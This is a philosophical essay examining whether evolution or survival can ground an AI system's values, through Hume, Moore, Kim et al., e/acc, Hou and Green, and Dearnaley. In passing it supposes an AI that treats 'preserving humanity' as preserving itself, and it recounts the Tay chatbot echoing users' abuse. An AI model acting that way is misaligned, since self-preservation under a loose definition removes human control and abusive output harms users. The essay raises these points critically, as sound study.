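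The Spectator objected that same month that evolution produces moral obligations as much as it shapes a falcon's beak. Huxley could agree, since he had already granted that moral feelings evolved. But the objection does count against his view that morality and nature are opposed. Selection favours a bird that feeds her sister's chicks when the benefit is large enough, and it favours parental care in many species, so doing the right thing sometimes means doing what selection favours. It is safer to conclude that ethics must often oppose natural selection, and that selection favouring something is no evidence that it is right or wrong.

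Huxley and Spencer both wanted a society of mutual help, so they agreed on much about how people should behave. But they disagreed about whether evolution gives anyone a reason to want such a society.

### Three objections

People now use "naturalistic fallacy" for several mistakes. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* distinguishes defining moral concepts in natural terms, identifying moral properties with natural ones, and deriving moral conclusions from wholly non-moral premises. An argument can contain one of these mistakes without the others, so it helps to treat Hume's and Moore's objections separately.

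David Hume, in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a much-quoted paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, complained that writers on morality start with statements about what is the case and then, without explanation, move to statements about what ought to be. Applied to evolution, his point runs as follows:

1. The premises say only what is the case, for example that a certain kind of conduct helped people to survive.
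2. The conclusion says what people ought to do.
3. Premises about what is the case don't support a conclusion about what ought to be done, unless someone adds a premise about what is good or what ought to be done.
4. So the argument fails as it stands.

Hume gives an example earlier in the same section of the *Treatise*, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling that grows from it eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling destroys what gave it life, as does a child who murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume infers that we don't discover that the murder is wrong simply by discovering this relation.

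Philosophers call the ban on such inferences "Hume's Law", although Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that they disagree about what Hume's paragraph means. Some also reject the law, including John Searle, who argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Flew (1964) wrote against him in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*. A natural reply to Searle is that his derivation relies on the rule that people should keep their promises. Even if Searle was right, his example wouldn't help Spencer, because it depends on a promise and evolution doesn't involve one.

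G. E. Moore's objection is about meaning. It comes from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). In Spencer's case it goes:

1. If "good" meant "more evolved", then the question "Is more evolved conduct good?" would mean "Is more evolved conduct more evolved?"
2. People who understand the words can seriously wonder about the first of these questions, but not about the second.
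3. So "good" doesn't mean "more evolved".
4. The same test defeats every other definition, so "good" has no definition.

This is the open question argument. Moore thought goodness was a simple quality, in some ways like yellow. A physicist can say which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but those vibrations aren't what people mean by "yellow". In the same way, all good things might share some other property, such as being pleasant, but that wouldn't make it the meaning of "good". Moore called the mistake of defining "good" as such a property the "naturalistic fallacy".

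*Naturalistic Ethics*, his second chapter, makes a more specific charge about what Spencer had and hadn't proved:

1. Spencer's opening chapters argue that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved.
2. He then announces that such conduct has ethical sanction.
3. That follows only if more evolved conduct is better.
4. The opening chapters contain no argument that it is, and Spencer seems unaware that he needs one.
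5. The likeliest explanation is that he has confused "more evolved" with "better".

Different repairs answer different objections. Adding the premise "more evolved conduct is better" closes Hume's gap, and it passes Moore's test as long as nobody presents the premise as a definition. Defining "good" as "more evolved" would also close the gap, but it would face the open question argument. Spencer could answer the charge against him by supplying the missing argument. Moore admits that Spencer's third chapter tries to do this, using hedonism to explain why more evolved conduct is better.

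Moore didn't think the explanation worked. If pleasure is the only good, evolution is at best a guide to pleasure, and it is a reliable guide only if more evolved lives are always pleasanter. But Spencer seems to think it enough that more evolved conduct produces more life and that life is pleasant on balance. Suppose one future contains a million years of life with a surplus of 10 units of pleasure over pain per year, while another contains five million years with a surplus of 1 unit per year. A hedonist must choose the first because it has twice as much pleasure, but Spencer's two conditions favour the second because it has five times as much life. Moore concludes that Spencer may still be treating the amount of life as valuable in itself, alongside pleasure, without saying so.

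An AI adviser that took its values from Spencer would face the same ambiguity when choosing between more life and better life. His book contains a premise to support each choice, but he doesn't say which takes priority.

### Could goodness be a natural property after all?

In *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), the philosopher William Frankena accused Moore of begging the question. A hedonist who identifies goodness with pleasantness thinks they are one property, so saying that the hedonist confuses two properties merely restates the disagreement. On Frankena's view, a critic must first show that the properties are distinct before calling the hedonist's view a fallacy.

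That is a stronger objection to the label than to the open question test, since Moore does offer evidence that the two notions differ. But the evidence is weaker than he supposed, because a correct definition can leave a question open for someone who uses the word competently. A child who can pick out circles, for example, may still wonder whether every point on a circle is equally far from the centre. Nuccetelli and Seay report in *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* that philosophers agree Moore failed to refute every form of moral naturalism, though many still accept his argument against naturalists who claim that moral and natural words are equivalent in meaning.

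A naturalist can also give up the claim about meaning. People who knew what "water" meant could once wonder whether water was H₂O. The two words differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, as chemists established by experiment. Perhaps goodness will turn out to be a natural property in the same way.

John Post, in *From Is to Ought*, uses temperature to show what such a discovery involves. The temperature of a cup of coffee is, roughly, the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Nobody can deduce this from the motion of the molecules alone, and someone who knows the kinetic energy can still sensibly ask whether the coffee is hot. Physicists proposed the identity as a hypothesis and kept it because the resulting theory explained and predicted more than its rivals. The theory departed somewhat from the ordinary notion of temperature, but a new theory may revise a concept, as Einstein's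 did by dropping the assumption that mass is always conserved, so long as enough of the old concept survives for the new theory to be about the same thing.

Post applies this method to biological function. His hypothesis, which he calls a "bridge principle", is a version of selected-effects theory. But he says that moral principles can't be inferred from biological ones.

The claim that goodness is whatever promotes survival is much less plausible than the claim that water is H₂O. People could already identify water as the stuff that fills rivers and quenches thirst, and its chemistry explains why it behaves as it does. Promoting survival should similarly explain most of what people recognise as good. It explains why food, medicine and cooperation are good, but not why it is good to comfort the dying, who won't survive, or to spare an animal pain. Anyone who defends the claim must also specify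 whose survival counts. If it is the agent's own, a firefighter who dies saving a child has done something bad. If it is the species', returning a stranger's wallet is neither good nor bad, because it doesn't affect humanity's chances of survival.

A determined naturalist could dismiss these judgements, much as chemists tell people that fool's gold isn't gold. Chemists are justified in doing so because their theory explains far more than the old classification did. The survival theory would mainly explain why people came to approve of certain things, and Huxley had already pointed out that the same kind of history explains theft and murder.

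A thought experiment from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adds another difficulty. If explorers found a planet whose rivers held a clear liquid that wasn't H₂O, they could say that the inhabitants' word "water" referred to something else, and neither group would be mistaken. Now suppose that what the inhabitants call "good" is always what helps their species survive, while the explorers use the word for what makes lives go well. The inhabitants say it is good to abandon the sick, and the explorers say it isn't. The two groups seem to disagree about what to do, not merely to be discussing different things. Post believes that his method can withstand arguments of this kind, but the method would still require a successful theory of goodness as survival, and nobody has one. Other natural properties may be better candidates, such as the "natural goodness" that some philosophers find in a creature's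 living well as a member of its kind.

### The same gap in value alignment

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) brought the naturalistic fallacy into the debate about AI, though they used the name for Hume's point rather than Moore's. They call alignment "mimetic" if a system gets its values by imitating what people do, say or prefer, and "anchored" if its makers tie it to values that matter in their own right, such as honesty, fairness or health. A system anchored to honesty is honest even where most people aren't, instead of being only as honest as the average person.

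Their main example of what can go wrong is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robot wheelchair that learned to move through crowds by watching pedestrians did much better, keeping to the right as they did. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the people each machine learned from. The wheelchair's designers chose well-behaved pedestrians for it to imitate, and on a crowded New York street the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair". The choice of whom to copy was a value judgement, so Kim and colleagues class the wheelchair as a hybrid of the two approaches.

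A defender of imitation can add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is bad. People cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This is a good objection to copying behaviour, but not to copying the values people would endorse on reflection. Voting has a similar weakness. One research group used millions of answers about whom a self-driving car should save, and treated the option with the most points as the right one. Kim and colleagues reply that in 1838 Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

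The word "anchor" can mislead here because Kim and colleagues anchor a system to a value, such as health, whereas a biological anchor is a fact, such as which behaviour helped human ancestors to reproduce. An AI built to pursue whatever natural selection favoured would be mimetic in spirit. It would take evolution as its model, as Tay took Twitter users, and someone would have to justify that choice in either case.

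Anchored alignment also needs bridge premises. Kim and colleagues propose that a plan is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe it would still work if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Stealing a watch from an open display fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone who could get away with it stole them. They describe the test as resting on logic alone, without moral intuitions, but logic shows only that the thief's plan couldn't become general practice. Concluding that the theft is wrong also requires the premise that people shouldn't act on such plans, and by the paper's own principle, a moral conclusion requires a moral premise. The advantage of their approach is that others can examine this premise.

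### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological progress, including in AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its launch to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Like Spencer, they start from the claim that nature has a direction.

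They start from work by the physicist Jeremy England on "dissipative adaptation", in which matter driven by an outside energy source rearranges itself in ways that absorb and use up more of that energy. From this they infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency and intelligence as a faster way to do the same thing. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it directs resources towards the growth of civilisation. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the intelligence that spreads to the stars need not be human or even alive in the ordinary sense.

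The physics is shakier than this suggests. The essay cites a result about fluctuations, which in its simplest form is

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. It explains why eggs break and don't reassemble. But it compares each process with its own reverse, and doesn't say that among all the different futures open to us the one that produces most entropy is the most likely.

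Even if the tendency were real, that would be no reason to promote it. In a comment below the essay, one reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Ageing and epidemics also result from physical processes, and people resist them as best they can. Some defenders answer that fighting the universe is pointless, but if the future they favour is inevitable, it doesn't need a movement to promote it.

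Beff Jezos and bayeslord do seem to have a bridge premise. They want to spread "the light of consciousness/intelligence" and to preserve life as a "very special state of matter", which suggests that they think more conscious intelligence is good. Many people would find that plausible, but it supports acceleration only if acceleration is the best way to get more conscious minds, and a risk of destroying the existing ones would count heavily against it. They also say there is no need to worry about intelligent but unconscious machines because conscious ones will outcompete them, but they give no evidence for this. Their argument depends on this claim just as Spencer's depended on evolved lives being pleasant, since both need what nature favours to coincide with what is valuable.

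### What a bridge premise has to settle

None of this refutes the claim that an AI should protect human survival. Moore says that Jeremy Bentham's defence of utilitarianism contains the fallacy, but that the greatest happiness may still be the proper end of action, because Bentham might have had other reasons for thinking so. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, argues that Moore showed some naturalists to be inconsistent but didn't disprove naturalism. It is inconsistent to treat "what promotes survival is good" as both true by definition and an important moral discovery.

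The same goes for biological anchors. Their defenders may be right about what an AI should value, but they have to either state a bridge premise and argue for it or show that they don't need one. Dearnaley claims that his proposal in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* doesn't need one. Stating the premise matters because premises that sound almost the same can give an AI different targets.

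The adviser's choice between the welfare policy and the survival policy, which adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving the century, depends on why survival is good. If survival is good in itself, that supports the survival policy, but the adviser still needs to know how much suffering to accept for an extra percentage point. Spencer's premise is that survival is good because of the happiness it makes possible. Let V be the total happiness humanity can expect after this century if it survives. Leaving aside any effects within the century, the survival policy is worth about 0.01 × V, so it beats the welfare policy only if V is more than a hundred times the happiness that the welfare policy would add. If V is negative, because future lives would be miserable on balance, the survival policy does harm. A third premise is that survival is good because people now alive want it,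 which brings back all the difficulties of aligning AI with preferences. Epidemiologists and ecologists can help estimate the gain in survival odds, but their estimate will be the same whichever premise the adviser uses.

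## Human survival as the first value: Hou and Green's proposal

Unlike Spencer, Hou and Green put survival first without relying on happiness. They argue that valuing human extinction is contradictory, because without humans nobody would be left to value anything. If the argument works, the bridge premise follows from logic and nobody has to choose it.

### Five values and how to train on them

Hou and Green list what a human group needs to continue existing. People have to survive now, which requires food, shelter, health and some protection from disasters. They also need "sustainable intergenerational existence", meaning children and an environment those children can live in. They need society, because nobody survives infancy or serious illness alone, and education, because humans lack the detailed instincts of other animals and have to teach their young instead. The fifth value is truth,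 or at least beliefs true enough to prevent dangerous mistakes such as eating poison.

These are requirements for groups, so a childless person does nothing wrong by this standard, and neither does a soldier who dies defending others. But a powerful AI system should respect all five values because its actions could affect the whole species.

The five values are too abstract to train on directly. Someone comparing two chatbot answers can't easily tell which one does more for intergenerational existence. Hou and Green would therefore have organisations derive mid-level principles from the values, and specific rules from those principles. Developers would then use the rules in existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, many developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless without saying what "harmless" covers. Under this proposal, a harmless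 model is one that doesn't threaten survival, intergenerational existence, society, education or truth.

The values Hou and Green propose give developers a checklist, but no way to decide between two values that conflict. For example, publishing the genetic sequence of a deadly virus might serve truth and education while endangering survival. Different societies will also interpret the values differently, and Hou and Green leave open whether one AI system can be aligned with people whose interpretations clash.

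Hou and Green find wide support for their list. All seventeen of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals fit under its first four headings, and they think every goal presupposes the fifth, truth. The published AI principles of five technology companies cover everything on the list except education. This support shows that many people want these things, but not that they want them for the sake of the species. Gender equality, for example, comes under "society", but most people who campaign for it do so because women are entitled to it, whether or not it helps humanity survive.

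### Is it a contradiction to value extinction?

Hou and Green take the priority of human existence from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could consistently will everyone to follow. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) objects that this test assumes a community of human agents but doesn't require that there be one. Modern technology could end that community, so he proposes a new imperative that people's actions be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it mainly to public policy, since private individuals rarely have the power to end human existence.

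The argument from contradiction is an addition by Hou and Green. In steps, it runs:

1. Humans are the only known organisms capable of moral evaluation.
2. So if humans died out, valuing would end.
3. So anyone who values human extinction values the end of valuing.
4. Valuing the end of valuing is a contradiction.
5. So we must value human survival.

The argument's first step may not stay true. Hou and Green discuss a conscious AI with values of its own. If one existed, human extinction wouldn't end valuing, and the argument would support protecting valuers in general rather than humans in particular.

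The third step confuses what people want with its side effects. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites the philosopher Todd May, who argues that human extinction might be desirable because people inflict so much torment on other animals. He may well be wrong, but he values an end to the torment, and the end of valuing would be a side effect of achieving it.

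Even someone who did want valuing to stop wouldn't be contradicting themselves. They value something now and want no valuing later, whereas a contradiction would require them to value something and not value it at the same time. Similarly, parliaments vote to dissolve themselves, and a dying patient who refuses treatment may want all experience to end. Jonas agrees, writing that people can think of humanity ending without contradicting themselves, and that a generation could consistently accept the non-existence of later ones in exchange for its own happiness. He thinks this would be wrong, but that the ultimate grounds for saying so "can only be metaphysical". Hou and Green reach the same conclusion through an argument he rejects.

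The last step also has a gap. Someone who doesn't value survival may be indifferent to it rather than value extinction, just as a person who doesn't value opera doesn't have to want opera houses to close.

A more modest argument, which doesn't rely on the contradiction, is that survival must come first because every other good depends on it. But a precondition of something good need not be good. Courage in firefighters requires fires, but that is no reason to want more fires. Where a precondition is worth having, its value may come entirely from what it makes possible. A concertgoer needs a ticket to hear the music, but the ticket isn't more important than the music. Survival plainly has to come before flourishing in time. To use this as a rule for choosing between the survival policy and the welfare policy, survival would also have to be more important, and the argument doesn't establish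 that.

The other four values inherit these problems. Hou and Green argue that people who sought falsehood would soon drink poison or walk off cliffs. This shows that a group needs practical truths, but a false belief about the age of the stars does not threaten survival. The argument supports truth only as far as survival requires it, and the same goes for society and education.

The best reply is to appeal to agreement rather than logic. Almost everything people value, from music to justice to their grandchildren's happiness, needs people, so even moral traditions that disagree about much else can agree that human survival matters. Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that a Christian ethics based on Aquinas strongly supports reducing extinction risk, though for different reasons from those of secular campaigners. Extinction is also irreversible,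 so people who are unsure what is best have reason to avoid it while they work that out.

I find this much more convincing than the reductio, and it doesn't depend on any single moral theory being right.

But when people value survival for the sake of their other values, their support lasts only as long as survival serves those values. A parent who wants humanity to continue so that her grandchildren can live well has no such reason to want a future in which they live in misery. The agreement therefore justifies treating survival as one very weighty constraint among other values, but not as a goal that overrides them all.

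### Ten billion people or ten thousand

Suppose an AI system can steer the world towards either of two futures. In the free future, ten billion people live in free societies, and humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving each century. In the supervised future, ten thousand people live under permanent surveillance, which stops anyone from building a dangerous weapon, and humanity's chance of surviving each century is 99.9 percent. Each population stays the same size for as long as it survives.

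| | Free future | Supervised future |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving one century | 99% | 99.9% |
| Chance of surviving a hundred centuries | 37% | 90% |
| Expected number of people alive after one century | 9.9 billion | 9,990 |

If the only rule is to maximise the chance that humanity survives, the supervised future is the one to choose, because its risk of extinction is ten times lower. This advantage grows over time. A 0.99 chance of surviving each period becomes about 0.37 over a hundred periods, while a 0.999 chance becomes about 0.90. The rule also permits shrinking the population from ten billion to ten thousand, for instance by preventing nearly all births, unless doing so endangers the species.

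In practice, a survival-only rule would often favour the free future, so the numbers may seem rigged. One epidemic could wipe out a small colony, while billions of people spread over several continents would be harder to kill. But the rule would favour the free future only while humanity was more likely to survive in it, and a capable AI system might be good at finding the exceptions.

One repair is to count people. The free future then scores nearly a million times higher after one century. Over the whole future, it still contains about a hundred thousand times as much human life, even though at these odds humanity lasts on average for another 99 full centuries in the free future and 999 in the supervised one. But counting people adds the value judgement that more people are better. It would also rank a hundred billion wretched people above ten billion happy ones at the same odds, and avoiding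 that requires adding well-being as a further value.

Another repair is to set a threshold for safety. Hou and Green say that questions about flourishing have to wait until the question of survival has been "satisfactorily answered", which suggests that some level of safety is enough. If the threshold is 98.5 percent, both futures pass and we can choose between them by how much freedom they allow, but if it is 99.5 percent, only the supervised future passes. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of freedom.

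A rule against causing extinction is better than a rule to minimise its probability, because it doesn't require anyone to dismantle a world that already resembles the free future. But almost any large project slightly changes the probability of extinction, so the rule needs a limit on how much extra risk is acceptable, and the benefits that justify taking a risk have to come from other values.

The other four values don't settle which future is better. Ten thousand supervised people can raise and teach children, live together, and know enough true things to stay alive. Hou and Green derive each value from what continued existence requires, so none of them gives a reason to prefer a future where humanity is less likely to survive. They add that the values can also support flourishing if people interpret them more generously. That interpretation would favour the free future, but it relies on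 some idea of a good life, which the requirements of existence don't provide.

The wording of Jonas's imperative matters too. One version forbids endangering "an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth", which favours the supervised future. The version about "genuine human life" might favour the free future, depending on what counts as genuine. Jonas also holds that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighs happiness, a view Spencer would have found monstrous.

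### Who has to survive?

Even a rule that is only about survival has to specify who must survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes several futures in which *Homo sapiens* still exists but many people would say that humanity doesn't. In one, a catastrophe leaves a single couple who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

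The reverse can happen too. Biologists often define a species by which organisms can breed with one another. Suppose that parents edit their children's genes a little in each generation, until their descendants could no longer have had children with anyone alive today. Nobody has died early and every generation has loved the next, but by that definition *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable, and he defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, another philosopher who works on extinction risk, would include in humanity any new kinds of moral agent that humans create. Both definitions could cover uploads, which are human minds copied from brains onto computers.

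Finneron-Burns disagrees. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would end if machines replaced people, even if the machines did everything people can do. To explain why bodies matter, she suggests borrowing Bernard Williams's idea that it can matter to us that our own species writes the music, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

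An AI system's makers would have to choose between these definitions, and the wrong choice could be disastrous. On Bostrom's definition, a sufficiently intelligent AI built on Earth is already part of humanity, so it could obey an instruction to preserve humanity by preserving itself. Derek Shiller has argued that if artificial minds would live much better lives than humans, people should engineer their own extinction to free up resources for those minds. A strict biological definition rules out counting such a replacement as human survival, but an AI applying it might forbid parents to edit their children's genes, or try to stop humans from evolving. Hou and Green say that any moral claims of a conscious AI must not undercut the value of humans. That protects people from replacement by machines, but it leaves open whether people's modified descendants are human.

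Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why survival matters, which can't be settled by taxonomy. People who want to conserve something valuable that already exists will want future people to resemble us in mind and body. People who care most about which values govern the future could accept very strange descendants, as long as they became strange "for the right reasons".

### Why extinction would be bad

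A catastrophe that killed everyone would be terrible for its victims, and unlike the billions of deaths that will happen anyway, it would leave no one alive afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the second would be far worse, by more than the extra deaths can explain, because it would also cost humanity its whole future. Utilitarians would see the main loss as the happiness of later generations, while others would see it as what Parfit, following Henry Sidgwick, called the "ideal goods" of science, art and moral progress.

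The appeal to future happiness has a well-known difficulty. Many philosophers think we have reason to make people happy but not to create more happy people, and someone who is never born doesn't miss anything. In a paper that Queen's University summarises, Owen Clifton adds that a vast dystopia could contain more total happiness than a small utopia, though losing the utopia seems much worse. He considers whether the value of rational activity better explains why extinction is bad, and concludes that this explanation faces similar but stronger objections.

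In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. His argument doesn't depend on counting lives. He points to human capacities such as language, art and sensitivity to moral reasons, and Finneron-Burns notes that he wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive. In *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Fanciullo objects that any value added to the welfare of future people will sometimes conflict with their welfare, and that views that add such a value have no plausible way to resolve the conflict. He prefers to rely on welfare alone.

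Samuel Scheffler starts from people who are alive now. He asks readers to imagine that everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, but that nobody dies early. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler says that the imminent end of the human race would threaten our ability to lead "value-laden lives" more than our own deaths do. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see little point in starting a project that would take fifty years. Cholbi accepts that people have reason to hope that others will outlive them, but doubts that this hope requires the outlook on value that Scheffler describes.

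Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, thinks that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity dies out. Extinction is certain eventually, and he finds no impersonal reason to prefer a later date. But he thinks people can reasonably care about the timing from their own point of view, because they want successors. Finneron-Burns defends a related view based on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. In her view, the suffering, early deaths and psychological trauma of existing people can make extinction wrong, but the absence of future people can't, since nobody is there to object. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong past people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those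 sacrifices less worthwhile.

Not everyone thinks extinction would be bad. Mogensen discusses David Benatar, who holds that it would be better if there were no more people at all. In his later work, Parfit himself wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

Several of these reasons favour the free future over the supervised one, even though the free future is less safe. It contains far more happiness if its people live well, it leaves more room for art and science, and it is closer to the flourishing that Frick wants to sustain. Scheffler's concern might favour the supervised future, since people with long projects want to be confident of having successors.

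The reasons concern happiness, achievement, the meaning of people's projects and what the living owe to the dead. None of them is a biological function. Natural selection may explain why people want descendants, but Scheffler's argument depends on their wanting successors, not on how they came to want them. All these arguments would be just as strong if the human species had no biological function.

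## Evolved human psychology as the target: Dearnaley's proposal

Scheffler's argument starts from what living people care about, and natural selection helps explain why they care about it. Roger Dearnaley wants to use that explanation to define an AI's target. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he imagines AI systems that are already aligned well enough to want to learn the rest of what people value, and that ask for a definition of "human values". He would refer them to evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped the way people think, feel and behave. He defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have.

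Dearnaley doesn't claim anyone can list those preferences yet. He describes much of today's evolutionary psychology as "plausible just-so-hypotheses", because inventing a story about how a preference evolved is easier than testing it. People and AI systems would have to nearly complete the field before they could finish the list, but he thinks that is more tractable than solving moral philosophy.

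### What the proposal would replace

Dearnaley's proposal is an alternative to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). Under Yudkowsky's scheme, an AI would predict what a wiser, better-informed humanity would want, look for the desires that converge, and build its utility function from those.

Nobody knows whether the desires would converge, or whether they would always converge on the same answer. A person who first became more knowledgeable and then kinder might end up with different values from one who changed in the opposite order. Dearnaley calls the definition "somewhat hand-wavy" and thinks it too vague to stake humanity's survival on. An evolutionary definition refers to preferences people already have, so nobody has to imagine ideal people. It also comes with a theory of why people have those preferences and when they are likely to be misled by them.

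### An AI as a beaver's dam

An organism's phenotype is its body and behaviour, as its genes and surroundings shape them. The biologist Richard Dawkins's "extended phenotype" also includes things the organism makes. Genes that lead beavers to build better dams will spread, just as genes for better teeth would, if better dams help beavers leave more young. The dam has no offspring, so it has no fitness of its own. Dearnaley argues that human tools, from stone axes to AI systems, belong to our extended phenotype in the same way. Selection shapes a dam for the beaver's benefit, and engineers likewise assume that a product exists to benefit people.

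The comparison between beaver dams and AI is loose. Selection can improve dams because beavers differ genetically in how they build, but genetic differences between engineers don't explain why one AI model is better than another. Engineers also choose an AI's purpose, and they can choose a bad one.

The dam analogy also suggests the wrong beneficiary. A dam serves the family of beavers that built it, so an AI on that pattern would serve its builders and their relatives. Dearnaley avoids this result by relying on fairness instead of the analogy. He points out that humans are social animals with an evolved sense of fairness, which other primates that live in large groups share. Each member of a group respects the others' interests in return for the same treatment. He concludes that an AI should count every member of society equally, which now means all of humanity and, to some extent, its dogs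 and cats.

### What the definition leaves open

Dearnaley lists a liking for flowers, seashores, honesty, "freedom-within-certain-limits" and temperatures of about 75°F among evolved human values. Some evolved desires are purely selfish, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else.

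These values form only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose people's shared intuitions rank the results of the survival policy and the welfare policy below a world where everyone thrives and above extinction, but don't rank the two policies against each other. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, so it either ranks one policy above the other or gives them equal value. Under Dearnaley's definition, an AI is aligned in either case. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of unranked outcomes, and ten of them can be put in 3,628,800 different orders. Dearnaley says this leaves "a lot of good design choices". In this example, one of those choices is whether the AI adviser should favor the survival policy or the welfare policy, so the definition doesn't resolve the adviser's dilemma.

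Dearnaley does suggest treating survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a soft one, because extinction is irreversible. That would favour the survival policy. But this is a recommendation about handling risk, and he doesn't show that shared intuitions already contain such a rule.

The theory of error starts from the fact that human preferences evolved among Stone Age hunter-gatherers in Africa and haven't caught up with modern life. A taste for sugar and fat now leads to diabetes and heart attacks. Dearnaley expects AI systems to consider whether they should respect that taste, the tastes people would have if they had evolved perfectly for today's environment, or some compromise. They might also offer drugs like Ozempic, which adjust people's appetites to suit their surroundings. He admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer the question of which tastes to respect.

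His own answer draws on how societies mostly leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warning labels and social pressure when the stakes are higher. So he would have AI systems discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more evolved", though perhaps only by a limited amount. When a commenter said that this continues Yudkowsky's idea instead of replacing it, Dearnaley agreed that calling it an alternative was an oversimplification. The doubts about convergence therefore apply again in the very cases where evolved values go wrong.

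### Why an aligned AI would get no moral weight

A being has moral weight if its interests count for their own sake. Dearnaley argues that an aligned AI should have none:

1. Fairness and similar intuitions evolved because they help self-interested beings to cooperate.
2. People can't choose the goals of another evolved being, so they have to bargain with it.
3. The makers of an AI can choose its goals, at least once they have solved the technical problem of alignment.
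4. Giving an AI moral weight therefore uses a strategy for bargaining where none is needed, and it may hand power to a system that turns out to be dangerous.
5. A fully aligned AI would care about human well-being for its own sake and about its own only as a means, so it would refuse moral weight if anyone offered it.

He compares such an AI to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants diners to eat it. He grants that this feels exploitative, and thinks it feels that way because no such creature could evolve.

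In Dearnaley's proposal, a being's moral weight depends on whether its goals come from evolution, not on what it is made of. Uploaded human minds and machines that had evolved in the physical world would both have moral weight. Dearnaley considers consciousness irrelevant, because an alliance works equally well whether or not the ally has experiences. He cautiously favours granting moral weight to poorly aligned systems of roughly human ability if nobody can build safer ones.

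One commenter objected that a sentient being's suffering matters "full stop", regardless of evolution, and that respecting it needn't endanger anyone, because society could store a risky system's files until it could treat the system properly. Dearnaley accepted this plan, provided the storage was secure enough. His acceptance weakens the fourth step, since counting a being's suffering doesn't require giving it power, just as the pain of dangerous prisoners matters even though they are locked up. The fifth step also has a gap. Sen argued that deprived people can learn to want too little for themselves, so someone's refusal of consideration doesn't show that they have no interests to consider.

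### What "should" means at each step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates explaining how people came to have moral beliefs from using evolution to decide what is right. Dearnaley says he is doing only the first. To avoid Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", he distinguishes three senses of "should". The descriptive sense, his default, means that humans generally judge as if one should. The fitness sense refers to whatever tends to increase an individual's inclusive fitness, and the engineering sense means that customers will be happier with a design. He labels most of his uses, so it is easy to see when he shifts between senses.

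| Claim | Sense of "should" | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools should serve their purpose well | Engineering | Is the purpose to please users or to give them more descendants? |
| Makers should align AI with human well-being | Fitness and engineering | What if the two senses conflict? |
| People shouldn't treat aligned AI as a fellow member of society | Fitness | Why should anyone care about fitness? |
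| Society should give uploaded minds moral weight | Descriptive and fitness | How much weight should copies of one person get? |
| Societies should suit their norms to their circumstances | Fitness | Are the norms that spread good ones? |
| Controlling untrustworthy AI is morally justified | Descriptive, by default | Whose moral judgement is this? |
| AI should, or shouldn't, indulge harmful cravings | Descriptive, by default | Does describing what societies do settle it? |

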